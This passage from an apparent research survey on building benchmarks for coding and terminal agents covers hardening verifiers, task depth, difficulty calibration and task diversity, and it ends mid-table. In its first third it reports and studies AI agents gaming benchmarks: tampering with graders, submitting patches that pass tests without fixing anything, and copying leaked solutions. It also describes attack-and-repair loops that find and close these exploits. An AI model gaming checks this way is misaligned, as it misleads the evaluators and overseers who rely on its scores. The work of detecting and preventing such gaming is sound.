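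In BenchJack's repair loop, a second coding agent patches the benchmark after each successful attack, and BenchJack then attacks again. A patch nearly always stopped the attack it was written for, but when BenchJack searched for a new one, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, three rounds brought the share below 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, which test desktop and web use. The zeros show only that one attacker, Claude Code, could find no more exploits. Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, whose graders ran where the agent could interfere with them, remained highly exploitable. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that such a design has to be rebuilt because no patch can separate the grader from the agent.

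### Hardening verifiers against stronger models

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues start by automatically rebuilding the separation between the agent and the verifier. Their system runs the reference solution in a disposable container, records which files it changes, and lists the expected outputs. The verifier then runs in its own container, which receives only the listed outputs, so the agent cannot alter the verifier directly.

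Next, an attacking model reads the verifier's code and makes up to three attempts to cheat. If one succeeds, a repairing model changes the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of outputs. The system accepts the repair only if a reviewing model finds that it hasn't changed what the task requires, a stored set of correct solutions still passes, and a new solver that sees only the instruction can complete the task. The attacker then tries again on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

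GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's weaker models, hardened tasks from Terminal-Bench and SETA. Three stronger models that had not helped with the hardening then tried to cheat on the tasks. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, the most successful of the three, as percentages of attempts. "Blind" attackers could not see the verifier's code. All the SETA tasks were already known to be exploitable, so their starting rates don't represent SETA as a whole.

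| Tasks | Version | Ordinary attempts that pass | Blind cheating | Cheating with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (102) | Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| | Separated only | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| | Fully hardened | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |
| SETA (155) | Original | 95.3 | 90.1 | 98.9 |
| | Separated only | 96.3 | 62.8 | 95.1 |
| | Fully hardened | 90.3 | 35.1 | 74.2 |

On Terminal-Bench, separation more than halved blind cheating, and the repairs more than halved it again. On SETA, Opus 5 still cheated at least once in three blind attempts on half of the hardened tasks. When it could read the verifier, it cheated successfully on 72% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 86% of the SETA tasks. Builders should therefore keep a verifier secret even after hardening it.

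The hardened verifiers still passed most correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, the pass rate for ordinary attempts changed by about two percentage points or less for each of the three models. On SETA, it fell by four to eight points. Nobody checked whether these passing attempts had actually solved their tasks, so part of the drop may come from rejecting incorrect solutions, but the hardened verifiers probably also reject some correct ones.

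Without the checks on repairs, the pass rate of Opus 5's ordinary attempts on Terminal-Bench dropped sharply, to 71.2%. In an image-classifier task, a repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but excluded a file that a new solver's program needed. The new solver's failure exposed the mistake. Zhong and colleagues had earlier relied on the reference solution alone when hardening KernelBench, which tests whether models can speed up programs for graphics processors. The final verifier stopped every attack in their evaluation, but it also rejected every ordinary solution until they relaxed it, because the repairs had disabled a standard technique that the reference did not use.

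Repeated rounds also worked better than one large repair. When the system collected up to 15 attacks and repaired the verifier once, Opus 5's blind attempts on Terminal-Bench succeeded 19–25% of the time, compared with 12% after the full loop. The recorded model fees for the full loop were about $1.65 per SETA task.

### Confirming exploits by running them

The hardening study used a model to judge whether a passing run had cheated. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tests such verdicts by running the code. The audit covers collections used to train coding agents, along with SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks have the same form. A patch counts as an exploit only if it passes the tests but behaves differently from the original repair on the same inputs.

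On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for an average of 57.8% over three trials, so an exploit rate is hard to interpret unless the attacking model is named. Both models had seen some of the tests and part of the original repair, which an agent being tested would not see. When Rajan hid the repair, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%, and 31% of its passing "exploits" were actually correct fixes. A patch can also behave differently from the original repair without being wrong. With the repair visible, Sonnet 5.5 found exploits that differed from it on a case described in the task for only 21.8% of tasks.

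Weak tests also let errors into training data. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and were then used in training the open model SWE-agent-LM-32B. On a case described in the task, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the original fix, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of all 873 to be wrong. The corresponding rate of wrong fixes in a second collection, R2E-Gym, was 5.4%. No person labelled these cases, and the 6.9% rose to 10.5% when a second model also reviewed the patches and a patch counted as wrong if either model judged it so. An evaluator who reused these environments as a test would count similar wrong fixes as successes.

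Models were poor at repairing the tests. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 61.9% rejected the original, correct fix. In one trial of the repair process, a judging model classified seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Builders can catch both problems by running every new test on the correct solution and on the exploit it is meant to block.

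Fixing unfair tasks doesn't remove shortcuts. Rajan attacked 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, the version that Dan and colleagues had repaired, and confirmed exploits on 23. Terminal-Bench 4.1 had far fewer exploitable tasks, 2 out of 62. On Terminal-Bench-Science, an agent with up to an hour per task failed to cheat on any of 61 tasks. But when Rajan corrupted the correct outputs for 40 of the benchmark's tasks in known ways, 5 of the verifiers accepted results that were wrong beyond their stated precision. The earlier attacks had not exploited any of these 5.

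### What each remedy misses

Isolation stops an agent from tampering with the verifier, but it does not strengthen a weak check. An agent can still submit an empty program or a copied answer as legitimate output. Some tasks cannot be verified in an ordinary container. Zhong and colleagues mention one that requires securely deleting a file, which leaves the same visible result as ordinary deletion.

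Attack-and-repair rounds reveal only the shortcuts that the attacker can find. With only three attempts, an attacker may miss a shortcut by chance, and a much weaker attacker may never discover it. Letting the attacker read the verifier's code partly makes up for this. On one KernelBench task, attackers without the code missed one shortcut in all 49 attempts, while attackers with the code used it twice. Even so, Opus 5 found ways past verifiers that Luna had hardened. The builder should run the final attack with the strongest model available, preferably the one about to be tested, and repeat it when a stronger model becomes available.

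Private or newly generated tasks protect against contamination if they don't closely follow something public. They don't prevent shortcuts, and a new task can still contain a leaked solution. Testing a model through a company's servers also makes private tasks less private, because the company receives every instruction. If a model was trained on tasks from the same generator, new instances will also resemble its training data.

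Memorisation tests look for contamination after the fact, and their results are hard to interpret. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' passing solutions with the reference solutions on tasks that reorganise existing code. The overlap in added lines, calculated with the same formula as in CalibForge, averaged 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. For solutions of equal length, about two-thirds and one-half of the lines matched, respectively. The paper takes this as evidence against word-for-word recall, but the overlap could reflect either partial recall or the limited number of sensible ways to move code around.

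*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published research findings, instead compared papers from before and after each model's training cutoff. At equal difficulty, agents did not consistently score higher on the older papers, and a GPT-5 agent scored higher on the newer hard ones (31.0 against 22.6). The largest version of the analysis had only 40 tasks, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that further training on fresh data reduces how much exposure to test data raises scores, though it studied only small models and one mathematics benchmark. Like these tests, MirrorCode's screen could reduce the concern about memorization but not rule it out.

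Reading passing runs can catch errors that every earlier check missed, because the runs come from the tested model itself, but it is hard to decide which passes are wrong. *TestJack* (2026) writes new tests for each passing run, aimed at requirements the work may violate, and keeps only those that the reference solution passes. According to Rajan, it rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks, and 43.5% of those on DeepSWE. Rajan's own check of 1,344 DeepSWE passes confirmed 0.9% as wrong, but it counted a pass only if there was a difference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed. The two audits also used different models and runs. The true rate on DeepSWE may well lie between 0.9% and 43.5%.

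A model can review the runs first, preferably with access to the agent's reasoning. In a test by Bercovich and colleagues, a judge that wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate runs caught 82% of cheating runs when it saw the reasoning and 44% when it saw only the commands and their outputs. Those agents had been told to cheat, so their reasoning was probably more revealing than usual. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants readable solutions and tests in 89 tasks and records whether agents use them, which makes some cheating easier to detect, but it doesn't detect cheating that doesn't use the planted files.

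A reviewer checking the few successful runs on the longest tasks needs to read the full transcript as well as the finished work. A solution copied from a leaked file may be flawless, and only the command that opened the file will show where it came from, though there will be no such command if the model recalled the solution from training.

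## Making tasks that need many dependent steps

A task can pass all of these checks and still be short. When builders ask a generator for a longer task, it often adds more things to do, and an agent may handle all of them with one script. A task is long in METR's sense only if the agent has to carry out one step before it can know what the next should be. Huang and colleagues, in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, measured the extent to which existing tasks have this property, then built a pipeline to generate tasks that have it.

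### Work and depth

Builders usually report a task's length as the number of turns an agent takes. A turn is one model reply, which can contain any number of commands, and the output of those commands. The count depends heavily on the agent's habits. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), two differently trained versions of a model averaged 13.0 and 23.1 rounds on the same task, and the slower version succeeded less often. Token counts are no better, because they vary with the harness. In *SWE-Marathon*, a suite of very large programming projects, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in one harness and 4.8 million in another (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

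Huang and colleagues therefore describe a task by its work and depth, two quantities from parallel computing. They count work as if the agent already knew everything about the environment, so turns it needs to gather information add only to depth.

In the shop's migration, copying ten tables with different columns adds work, but an agent that knows the columns can copy them all in one turn. The unnamed second currency may add depth, because the agent must look at the old orders before converting them. It adds none if the agent can guess that the currency is euros or dollars and write a script that tests for both. The invoicing job that breaks after the switch adds a turn if the agent could not have anticipated the error message.

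Formally, the depth of a task is

$$D^* = \min_{\pi} \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} n_{\pi}(e)$$

Here π is a strategy, a rule for choosing the next commands based on everything the agent has seen so far. The set $\mathcal{E}$ contains every starting environment that fits the instruction but differs in details it leaves open, such as file contents, software versions and default settings. The number of turns π needs in environment *e* is $n_\pi(e)$. For each strategy, the formula takes the environment in which it needs the most turns, then picks the strategy with the shortest worst case. Work is the length, in lines, of the shortest sequence of commands that completes the task in its actual starting environment.

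Nobody can search through all strategies, so Huang and colleagues estimate work and depth. They estimate work by counting the lines of the reference solution. To estimate depth, they tell an agent that it has at most 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns, stop it when it reaches the limit, and record the smallest limit under which it passes. The agent gets up to two attempts at each limit. They do this with two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and take the lower estimate.

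Stating the limit gives the agent a reason to combine commands, but some models still don't. In a preliminary test, Huang and colleagues gave models either ten independent steps or a ten-step chain whose steps were all readable from the start. An agent can complete either in two or three turns by writing a script. With a limit of three turns, the two chosen models passed all 12 runs, but the older DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed none because it worked through the steps one or two turns at a time. Using that model would have measured how much work a task takes instead of how many dependent steps it has. As a control, Huang and colleagues encrypted each step with the answer to the one before, and no model completed six such steps in three turns.

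### An audit of 734 tasks

Huang and colleagues applied this method to 610 tasks from four generated collections and 124 tasks from two collections that people wrote or reviewed. One of the generated collections, from *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026), was built by extending existing tasks over repeated rounds. The depth figures cover only tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved in at least one of two runs without a turn limit.

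| Collection | Made by | Solved, of those sampled | Solved tasks that pass within 3 turns | Median depth | Median turns with no limit | Median lines in the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | Models | 94 of 100 | 100% | 1 | 5 | 58 |
| FACET | Models | 53 of 210 | 92% | 2 | 7 | 204 |
| SETA | Models | 91 of 100 | 98% | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Recursive Synthesis | Models | 58 of 200 | 79% | 2 | 7 | 119 |
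| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | People | 37 of 39 | 89% | 1 | 8 | 44 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | People, from recorded sessions | 68 of 85 | 90% | 1 | 9 | 11 |

Of the 296 generated tasks that were solved, 278 (94%) passed within three turns. In TMax and SETA, nearly nine in ten solved tasks needed only one turn, so the agent wrote every command before reading any output. But 94 of the 105 solved tasks from the human-curated collections (90%) also passed within three turns, so shallow tasks are common in both groups. The main difference is that the generated tasks involve more work, with a median solution of 68 lines compared with 17 for the human-curated tasks.

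The 94% is less certain than it looks because 314 of the 610 sampled generated tasks went unsolved and yielded no estimate. Of those, 299 came from FACET and Recursive Synthesis. If all 314 were deep, only 46% of the sample would pass within three turns. That is unlikely, since DeepSeek's runs without a limit averaged only 6 to 13 turns, depending on the collection, even with the unsolved tasks included. But an agent can give up early on a deep task, and some of the unsolved tasks may be broken. The finding is much more certain for TMax and SETA, where the model solved over 90% of the sample.

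Depth also helps to predict which tasks are hard for models. On the 105 solved human-curated tasks, deeper tasks tended to have lower published pass rates among other models, with a rank correlation of −0.31 after adjusting for work. The number of turns taken without a limit did not improve the prediction once depth was taken into account. Only tasks with both high work and high depth were clearly harder than the rest.

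Part of the link between depth and difficulty could be an artefact. If a task is hard for some other reason, both attempts may fail at a limit that was sufficient, which raises the depth estimate. When Huang and colleagues kept only the tasks that DeepSeek had passed in both of its unlimited runs, where such failures should be rare, the correlation strengthened to −0.43.

### Difficulty labels

Many generators accept a requested difficulty level and attach it to the finished task as a label. Huang and colleagues compared these labels with the published pass rates. A correlation of −1 would mean that harder labels always went with lower pass rates, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was between −0.07 and −0.11 for labels set during generation, and −0.46 for Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose authors rated their own tasks as easy, medium or hard. FACET labels every task "medium", so its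 labels don't distinguish harder tasks from easier ones.

The comparison somewhat favors Terminal-Bench, because its pass rates average 15 leaderboard submissions. The pass rates for the generated collections come from one or two models each, so they are noisier, which weakens any correlation. The generated labels also seem somewhat informative at the top of the scale. At TMax's hardest level, Gemini 3 Flash passed only 1 of the 59 tasks with published runs. Still, such a label mostly reflects what the builder asked for, so a builder who needs tasks of a certain difficulty has to have solvers attempt them.

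The human difficulty ratings are also consistent with measured depth. Of the 11 sampled Terminal-Bench tasks that their authors rated hard, 9 needed at least two turns, compared with 8 of the 28 rated easy or medium.

### Writing a task one segment at a time

In the few human-curated tasks that did need many dependent steps, agents spent their turns waiting for slow commands, reading long outputs, and recovering from mistakes caused by an old interface, a version's default setting or a truncated file. Unexpected problems like these are hard for a generator to invent from scratch, so Huang and colleagues have it work inside real software and record what goes wrong.

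The pipeline began with 136 software environments, mostly from the 1,530 packages of TerminalWorld. A judging model picked environments with real programs instead of stand-ins, several components that work together, and uncommon software. The pipeline kept at most one environment for each kind of system. It blocked network access during generation and testing so that the solver would face the same problems as the generator.

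The generator is an agent that explores the environment and plans one overall goal, usually split into six segments. For each segment, it writes an instruction, does the work, and then writes the reference script and checks based on what the software actually did. The next segment starts from the state the last one left. Meanwhile, a clean container replays the scripts, so they cannot depend on a change the generator made by hand and did not record.

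Each segment of a task must contain a key step. At this step, the usual method fails in this environment, which can be discovered only by running the commands. The next segment must use a result that exists only once the key step is done. The last segment changes the whole system, for example by moving it to a new directory, and everything built earlier must still work.

The checks have to detect the key step too, or an agent could skip it. If *V* is 1 when a segment's checks all pass and 0 otherwise, the design requires

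$$V(\text{before}) = V(\text{key step removed}) = 0, \qquad V(\text{complete}) = 1$$

The three states are the state before the segment begins, the state after running the reference script without its key step, and the state after running the full script. Only the last condition decides whether the pipeline accepts a task. Every segment must pass when the pipeline replays the whole reference solution in a fresh container. The pipeline accepted 105 of the 136 tasks, at about $1.08 each in generation fees.

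One accepted task concerns a plugin that adds a type of private network connection to Linux. The agent has to configure the plugin's source code, build it, make it work with the installed version of the program pppd, package it, make the package installable, and move the installation. In the third step, the obvious approach is to copy the plugin into the directory for pppd's version. The copy succeeds, but pppd looks for plugins elsewhere unless it is given the full path, so the agent can confirm that the plugin works only by loading it with that path. In the fourth step, an ordinary archive unpacks without errors, but its contents fail anywhere other than the original location because the files contain absolute paths. After the final move, a service file still points to the old location.

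During a test, the agent receives the segments one at a time in the same session. It doesn't learn whether a segment passed, and the run stops at the first failure.

### Whether the steps really depend on each other

Other pipelines also try to make later steps depend on earlier ones. Hu and colleagues define a task's horizon by its longest chain of dependent stages. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) connects business procedures through shared resources and through outputs that later procedures need. Its 1,050 tasks have reference runs of between 64,000 and 1 million tokens. But a script can carry out dependent operations in order if its writer can foresee the results, so a chain of stages doesn't show how often the agent has to stop and read. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* gives a stricter guideline that even an optimal policy must be unable to skip a step added for depth.

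Huang and colleagues tested their own tasks by replaying the reference solutions with parts removed. The generator never saw the results.

| Change to the reference solution | What should fail | How often it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the checks before the segment's work | That segment | 601 of 602 (99.8%) |
| Remove the segment's key step | That segment | 598 of 604 (99.0%) |
| Remove the key step, then run the next segment's script | The next segment | 421 of 500 (84.2%) |

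The first two results show that the checks nearly always detect missing work. The third tests dependence directly, and in about one case in six the next segment passed without the earlier key step. An agent still couldn't pass the task this way, because it would already have failed the earlier segment, but some segments depend less on earlier ones than the design intended.

Removing steps from one solution does not show that every other solution needs them. The turn limits provide that evidence, and they suggest that the new tasks are far deeper than the older ones. DeepSeek solved 54 of the 105 new tasks, and those had a median depth of 40 turns, with none below 10. The software alone does not explain this depth, since 26 of the 35 original tasks that could be measured in the same environments needed only one turn, while all 35 of the corresponding new tasks needed at least 20.

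A depth of 40 is only approximate. It means that the models failed when limited to 20 turns and passed, or would have passed, when limited to 40. In the plugin task, DeepSeek passed in 37 turns with no limit, so the pipeline recorded 40 without testing that limit.

Delivering the segments separately could also inflate the figure, since an agent can't plan for instructions it hasn't received. To test this, Huang and colleagues merged the segments of 25 tasks into a single instruction per task. They report that depth did not fall for 17 of them. But for nine of the 17, DeepSeek didn't pass the merged task within the original limit, which could equally be because it overlooked something in an instruction of well over a thousand words. Depth fell for eight of the 16 merged tasks that it passed. For seven of them it fell by only one level, though at this end of the scale one level means half as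 many turns. Separate delivery therefore probably adds some depth, but not enough to explain the gap between these tasks and ones that pass within three turns.

### What the scores and times show

Huang and colleagues ran six models on the tasks, twice each and without a turn limit.

| Model | Runs passed | Segments completed | Turns in passing runs | Minutes in passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
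| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47% | 70% | 38 | 11.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 69% | 34 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40% | 64% | 53 | 14.9 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 30% | 50% | 62 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20% | 43% | 38 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 17% | 38% | 43 | 32.6 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5's score excludes 15 tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol's excludes 7 because of safety filters or empty responses. The models were therefore scored on different sets of tasks, and the three-point difference between them may mean nothing.

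Much of the spread comes from small differences that compound. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, these rates compound to 46% and 16%, close to the observed shares. The rates may also drop in longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that models become less accurate on each step as the number of steps grows. In *HandsOffBench*, a set of 32 everyday projects in a simulated world of web applications, Chua (2026) found that agents did substantially worse on subtasks inside a whole project than on the same subtasks in isolation.

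Some failures had little to do with depth. GLM-5.3-Flash ended 13% of its runs by breaking its own terminal session, often with a setting that closes the terminal as soon as any command fails. GPT-6 Luna submitted within three turns, without checking its work, in 18% of its runs. MiMo-V2.6-Flash hit a time or turn limit in 33% of its runs. A pass rate doesn't distinguish these failures from those caused by faulty tasks. Of the 90 tasks that all six models attempted, there were 29 that no model passed. Replaying the reference solutions shows that those 29 can be solved, but it doesn't show that their checks accept other correct solutions.

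The depth estimates depend on the two models used to measure them. Adding GLM-5.3-Flash lowered the estimate on 40 of the 160 older tasks it attempted, and took 11 of the 40 deepest tasks below five turns. It lowered the estimate on only 4 of the 54 new tasks, each by one level. The estimates may still be too high, since a stronger model, or one that knew the unusual software better, might need fewer turns. They can also be too low, because an agent may guess a hidden detail correctly and pass in fewer turns than a reliable strategy would need. Builders who report depth should name the models and harness they used and repeat the measurement when better models appear. The 51 new tasks that DeepSeek didn't solve have no depth estimate.

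A large depth also doesn't mean that a person would need days. Passing runs took between 6 and 46 minutes. Even if a person needed ten times as long as DeepSeek's 15 minutes, a typical task would take only two and a half hours. Huang and colleagues report no human times, so the tenfold figure is only an illustration. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 22-minute run of 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent's workspace. These tasks are a good test of whether an agent can keep adapting to what it finds.

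### Adjusting difficulty against solvers

Huang and colleagues build tasks with many dependent steps and then measure how hard they are. *CalibForge* instead revises each task until solvers of different strength get different results. Its authoring agent searches documentation, bug reports and programming forums for a real problem, writes a task based on it, and solves it. Other models then attempt the task, and the authoring agent reads their results and full transcripts.

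One version of the procedure uses three solvers and keeps a task when at least one passes and at least one fails. The other keeps a task when a designated stronger solver (in this case DeepSeek-V4-Pro) passes and a weaker one (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) fails. The agent uses any other result to guide the next revision. If both pass, it looks for a shortcut or makes the task harder. If both fail, it checks whether the instruction and tests are fair. If only the weaker solver passes, it treats a leaked solution or a misleading instruction as the likely cause. The cycle can repeat up to 50 times.

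Only 19% of tasks separated the stronger solver from the weaker one on the first attempt, even though every task had already been through the ordinary validity checks. In most of the other cases, both solvers passed. Within five attempts, 54% of tasks had separated the solvers at least once, rising to 93% within twenty. CalibForge finally kept 96%.

Those figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because each solver makes only one attempt per round. Suppose that both solvers pass a task 80% of the time and that revisions change nothing. The stronger will still pass while the weaker fails in 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, of rounds. The chance of seeing this at least once in *r* rounds is

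$$1 - (1 - 0.16)^r$$

which is 58% for five rounds and 97% for twenty. Luck alone could therefore produce a curve much like CalibForge's.

The training results are better evidence that the revisions helped. A model trained on 1,300 tasks made without solvers scored 17.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The score was 24.0% when the training tasks were made with feedback from a single solver and no fixed target, and 30.7% when they were made with the stronger-and-weaker rule. For evaluation, a builder should run each solver several more times on the finished task and use only those runs to describe the task's difficulty.

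Calibrating tasks so that solvers disagree does not make the tasks long. CalibForge gives each solver at most 30 minutes and 100 steps, and successful runs on its 5,431 tasks took a median of 21 steps. It also requires one solver to succeed, which excludes the unsolved tasks that evaluators need. Its authoring loop might still help a builder who wants many dependent steps, if it targeted a minimum number of turns under a stated limit instead of disagreement between solvers.

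### Projects contributed by hand

Desai and colleagues took the opposite approach and asked engineers for projects that were already very large. Eleven contributors wrote the 20 tasks in SWE-Marathon. In one, the agent rewrites Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, in another programming language, and about 3,600 tests check the result. In others, it builds a C compiler, a working copy of the chat service Slack, or a faster routine for a graphics processor. Experts estimate the projects would take a person 40 to 400 hours.

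People chose and wrote these tasks, along with a reference solution for each, and models helped test them. Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues usually had frontier agents attempt it three times, then read the logs to distinguish the agents' mistakes from flaws in the task. Another agent searched for ways to cheat.

None of the 13 combinations of model and harness passed more than 30% of the time, across 1,300 runs in total. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and stronger ones have appeared since. Agents submitted a way around the verifier in 132 runs, none of which received credit. The audit could count only attempts that left traces.

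The time limits complicate these results. Agents had between 2 and 10 hours and did not know the limit. To finish a project estimated to take an expert 400 hours, an agent had to work at least 40 times as fast. In a sample of 526 failures that Desai and colleagues could attribute to the agent, 31% were timeouts. Some of these runs might have passed with more time or a stated deadline, but long runs also contained a lot of waste. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Within each task, the fifth of runs that used the most tokens passed 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the fifth that used the fewest.

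Persistence also seems to be trainable. *Marathoner* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model trained for very long tasks beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Marathon. If that result holds up, a good score on such a suite may partly reflect persistence that a model has learned separately from broader engineering skill.

Nobody has published a depth estimate for SWE-Marathon, and the method of Huang and colleagues would be hard to apply to it. The median run takes 2,347 steps, so the turn limits would have to go far beyond 80, and each attempt could last hours. The removal tests would need much less compute because they replay only the reference solution. A builder could delete one intermediate component at a time and see which later parts stop working. This would show how much of a 400-hour project has to be done in order, but not how often the agent has to stop and read.

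## Keeping generated tasks varied and realistic

A suite of sound tasks with many dependent steps can still measure very little if the tasks are near-copies of one another or unlike any job people do. Inspecting tasks one at a time won't reveal the copies, so builders have to compare the tasks with each other, and then with real work.

### Why generators repeat themselves

When a prompt leaves a choice open, a model tends to fill it with whatever its training made most likely, so a thousand requests for an office task produce many variations on a few common ideas. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, measured this in three existing collections of tool-use training data. More than 75% of all tools, and over 90% in some cases, only look something up. In more than 90% of samples, the longest chain of dependent tool calls had a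 length of two or less.

One of the three collections used real online services, and it had the same bias. Services that change something usually require accounts and set-up, so the builders had mostly used those that only return information. The available tools allowed long chains of calls, but the generated tasks rarely included them. Shi and colleagues therefore converted code from real tool servers into Python functions, then planned each task around a chain of calls that altered something. Their samples averaged 4.26 dependent pairs of calls, compared with between 0.08 and 0.31 in the older collections.

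Using several generators may add less variety than builders hope. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes convergence both within one model's repeated answers and between models that different developers trained independently. Most task pipelines rely on structured templates, which can make convergence worse. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites evidence that such templates reduce the variety of a model's output.

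### Coverage and similarity

Measuring coverage requires a list of the work that the suite should represent, and the generator should not write that list. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used lists of work domains and skills from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They used a model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to these lists, and counted a domain or skill as covered if at least one task matched it. Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the domains and 85.4% of the skills.

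The number of tasks in a benchmark had little to do with how many domains it covered. GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks, covered 47.8% of the domains, while WebShop's 12,251 simulated shopping tasks covered 8.7%. But one task is enough to cover a domain, so builders should also report how tasks are spread across domains. Most benchmark tasks belonged to the computing and mathematics domain, which employs 7.6% of US workers. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, accounted for 1.4% of tasks.

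Measuring coverage doesn't detect when fifty tasks in one category are the same job with different names. The usual test turns each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction. Li, Jin and colleagues describe pipelines that use embeddings to reject near-duplicates, and others that sort candidates into clusters and choose from each.

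The wording of a task is an unreliable guide to what the agent has to do. In *AgentMercury* (2026), a collection of 43,300 generated business tasks in 4,326 environments, the tasks differed mainly in the tools they offered and much less in their language. Conversely, an instruction about a bakery and one about a law firm may both require the agent to merge two spreadsheets and remove the duplicates. Builders should therefore compare the reference solutions as well as the wording, after replacing names and file paths in the solutions with neutral ones.

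### How many independent tasks a suite contains

Agents' results give a more direct measure of sameness. A family is a group of tasks from one source, such as a template or an environment. If an agent that passes one task in a family nearly always passes the rest, the rest add little information. The correlation *r* between an agent's results on two tasks from the same family equals the share of the variation in results that lies between families. When *r* is 0, results within a family are no more alike than results across families, and when *r* is 1, an agent passes or fails all the tasks in a family together.

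Suppose *N* tasks form equal families of *m*, and each result has variance σ². Every task correlates with the *m* − 1 others in its family, so the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl(1 + (m-1)r\bigr)$$

With *N* independent tasks it would be σ²/*N*. The suite is therefore only as precise as a smaller number of independent tasks, which statisticians call the effective sample size:

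$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

For 1,000 tasks in 20 families of 50, with *r* = 0.3, the denominator is 15.7 and the effective sample size is about 64. At a pass rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with 3 for 1,000 independent tasks. Adding another 1,000 tasks to the same 20 families raises the effective sample size only from 64 to 65. Spreading the original 1,000 tasks over 200 families of 5 gives an effective sample size of 455.

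Measured values of *r* vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance questions derived from a set of rules. Each rule produced about 45 questions, and *r* was about 0.90, so the benchmark was equivalent to roughly 130 independent questions. Correcting for this widened the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5, too wide to separate the three leading models.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of 0.74 among variants of the same school mathematics template. Drawing 100 problems from 10 templates rather than 100 templates raised the standard deviation of the score from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points, and ordinary 95% intervals then contained the full-set score only 51% of the time. Among SWE-bench Verified tasks from the same software project, the median correlation was only 0.034, much of it because some projects have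 harder tasks than others. Even a low correlation matters when many tasks share a source. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a test with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 has an effective sample size equal to 29% of its prompt count.

The formula is an approximation. When families differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using their average size. Qiu found that the formula underestimated the extra spread on the mathematics templates by 13–21% because it ignores that the problems came from a limited pool. The formula also treats the families as a sample from a wider range of work, so an evaluator who cares only about those 20 families can be more confident in the score than it implies.

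Builders can estimate *r* from a few agents' results before deciding how many families to make. On SWE-bench Verified, results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict the spread for a typical new system, and results from three did almost as well. Builders can't get this estimate from a suite with very few families. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from only two projects and calculated 95% intervals by resampling those projects, the intervals contained the target 53% of the time.

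### NexForge's audit of its own tasks

Builders can also control variety by deciding on the mixture of tasks before looking for material. *NexForge* (Zhao, Lei et al., 2026) does this for training data. An agent starts from a description of a capability, such as command-line work, and researches what people in that field do. It then writes a profile that lists task types, deliverables, software environments and kinds of source material, with a weight for each option. The pipeline also collects short scenarios that describe a working situation without specifying a task. For each scenario, it removes incompatible options from the profile, samples from the rest by weight, and only then finds or creates the files. A model judged that 81% of the resulting combinations suited their scenario, compared with 7% when the pipeline did not remove incompatible options.

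A set of 2,000 terminal tasks covered all 24 task types, all 20 software environments and all 167 file types in the pipeline's profile. The pipeline wrote that profile itself, so this coverage is not evidence about work the profile omits. Zhao and colleagues report that the ten most frequent task "signatures" make up 20.6% of their 3,600 terminal tasks and 15.1% of their 2,000 office tasks. These figures may be unreliable, because the corresponding figures for two reduced versions of the pipeline are identical to each version's share of software-engineering tasks. The share of software-engineering tasks is the clearer measure of concentration.

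| Version of the 2,000 terminal tasks | Software engineering | System administration | Data processing | Trained model's mean score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (range over four runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
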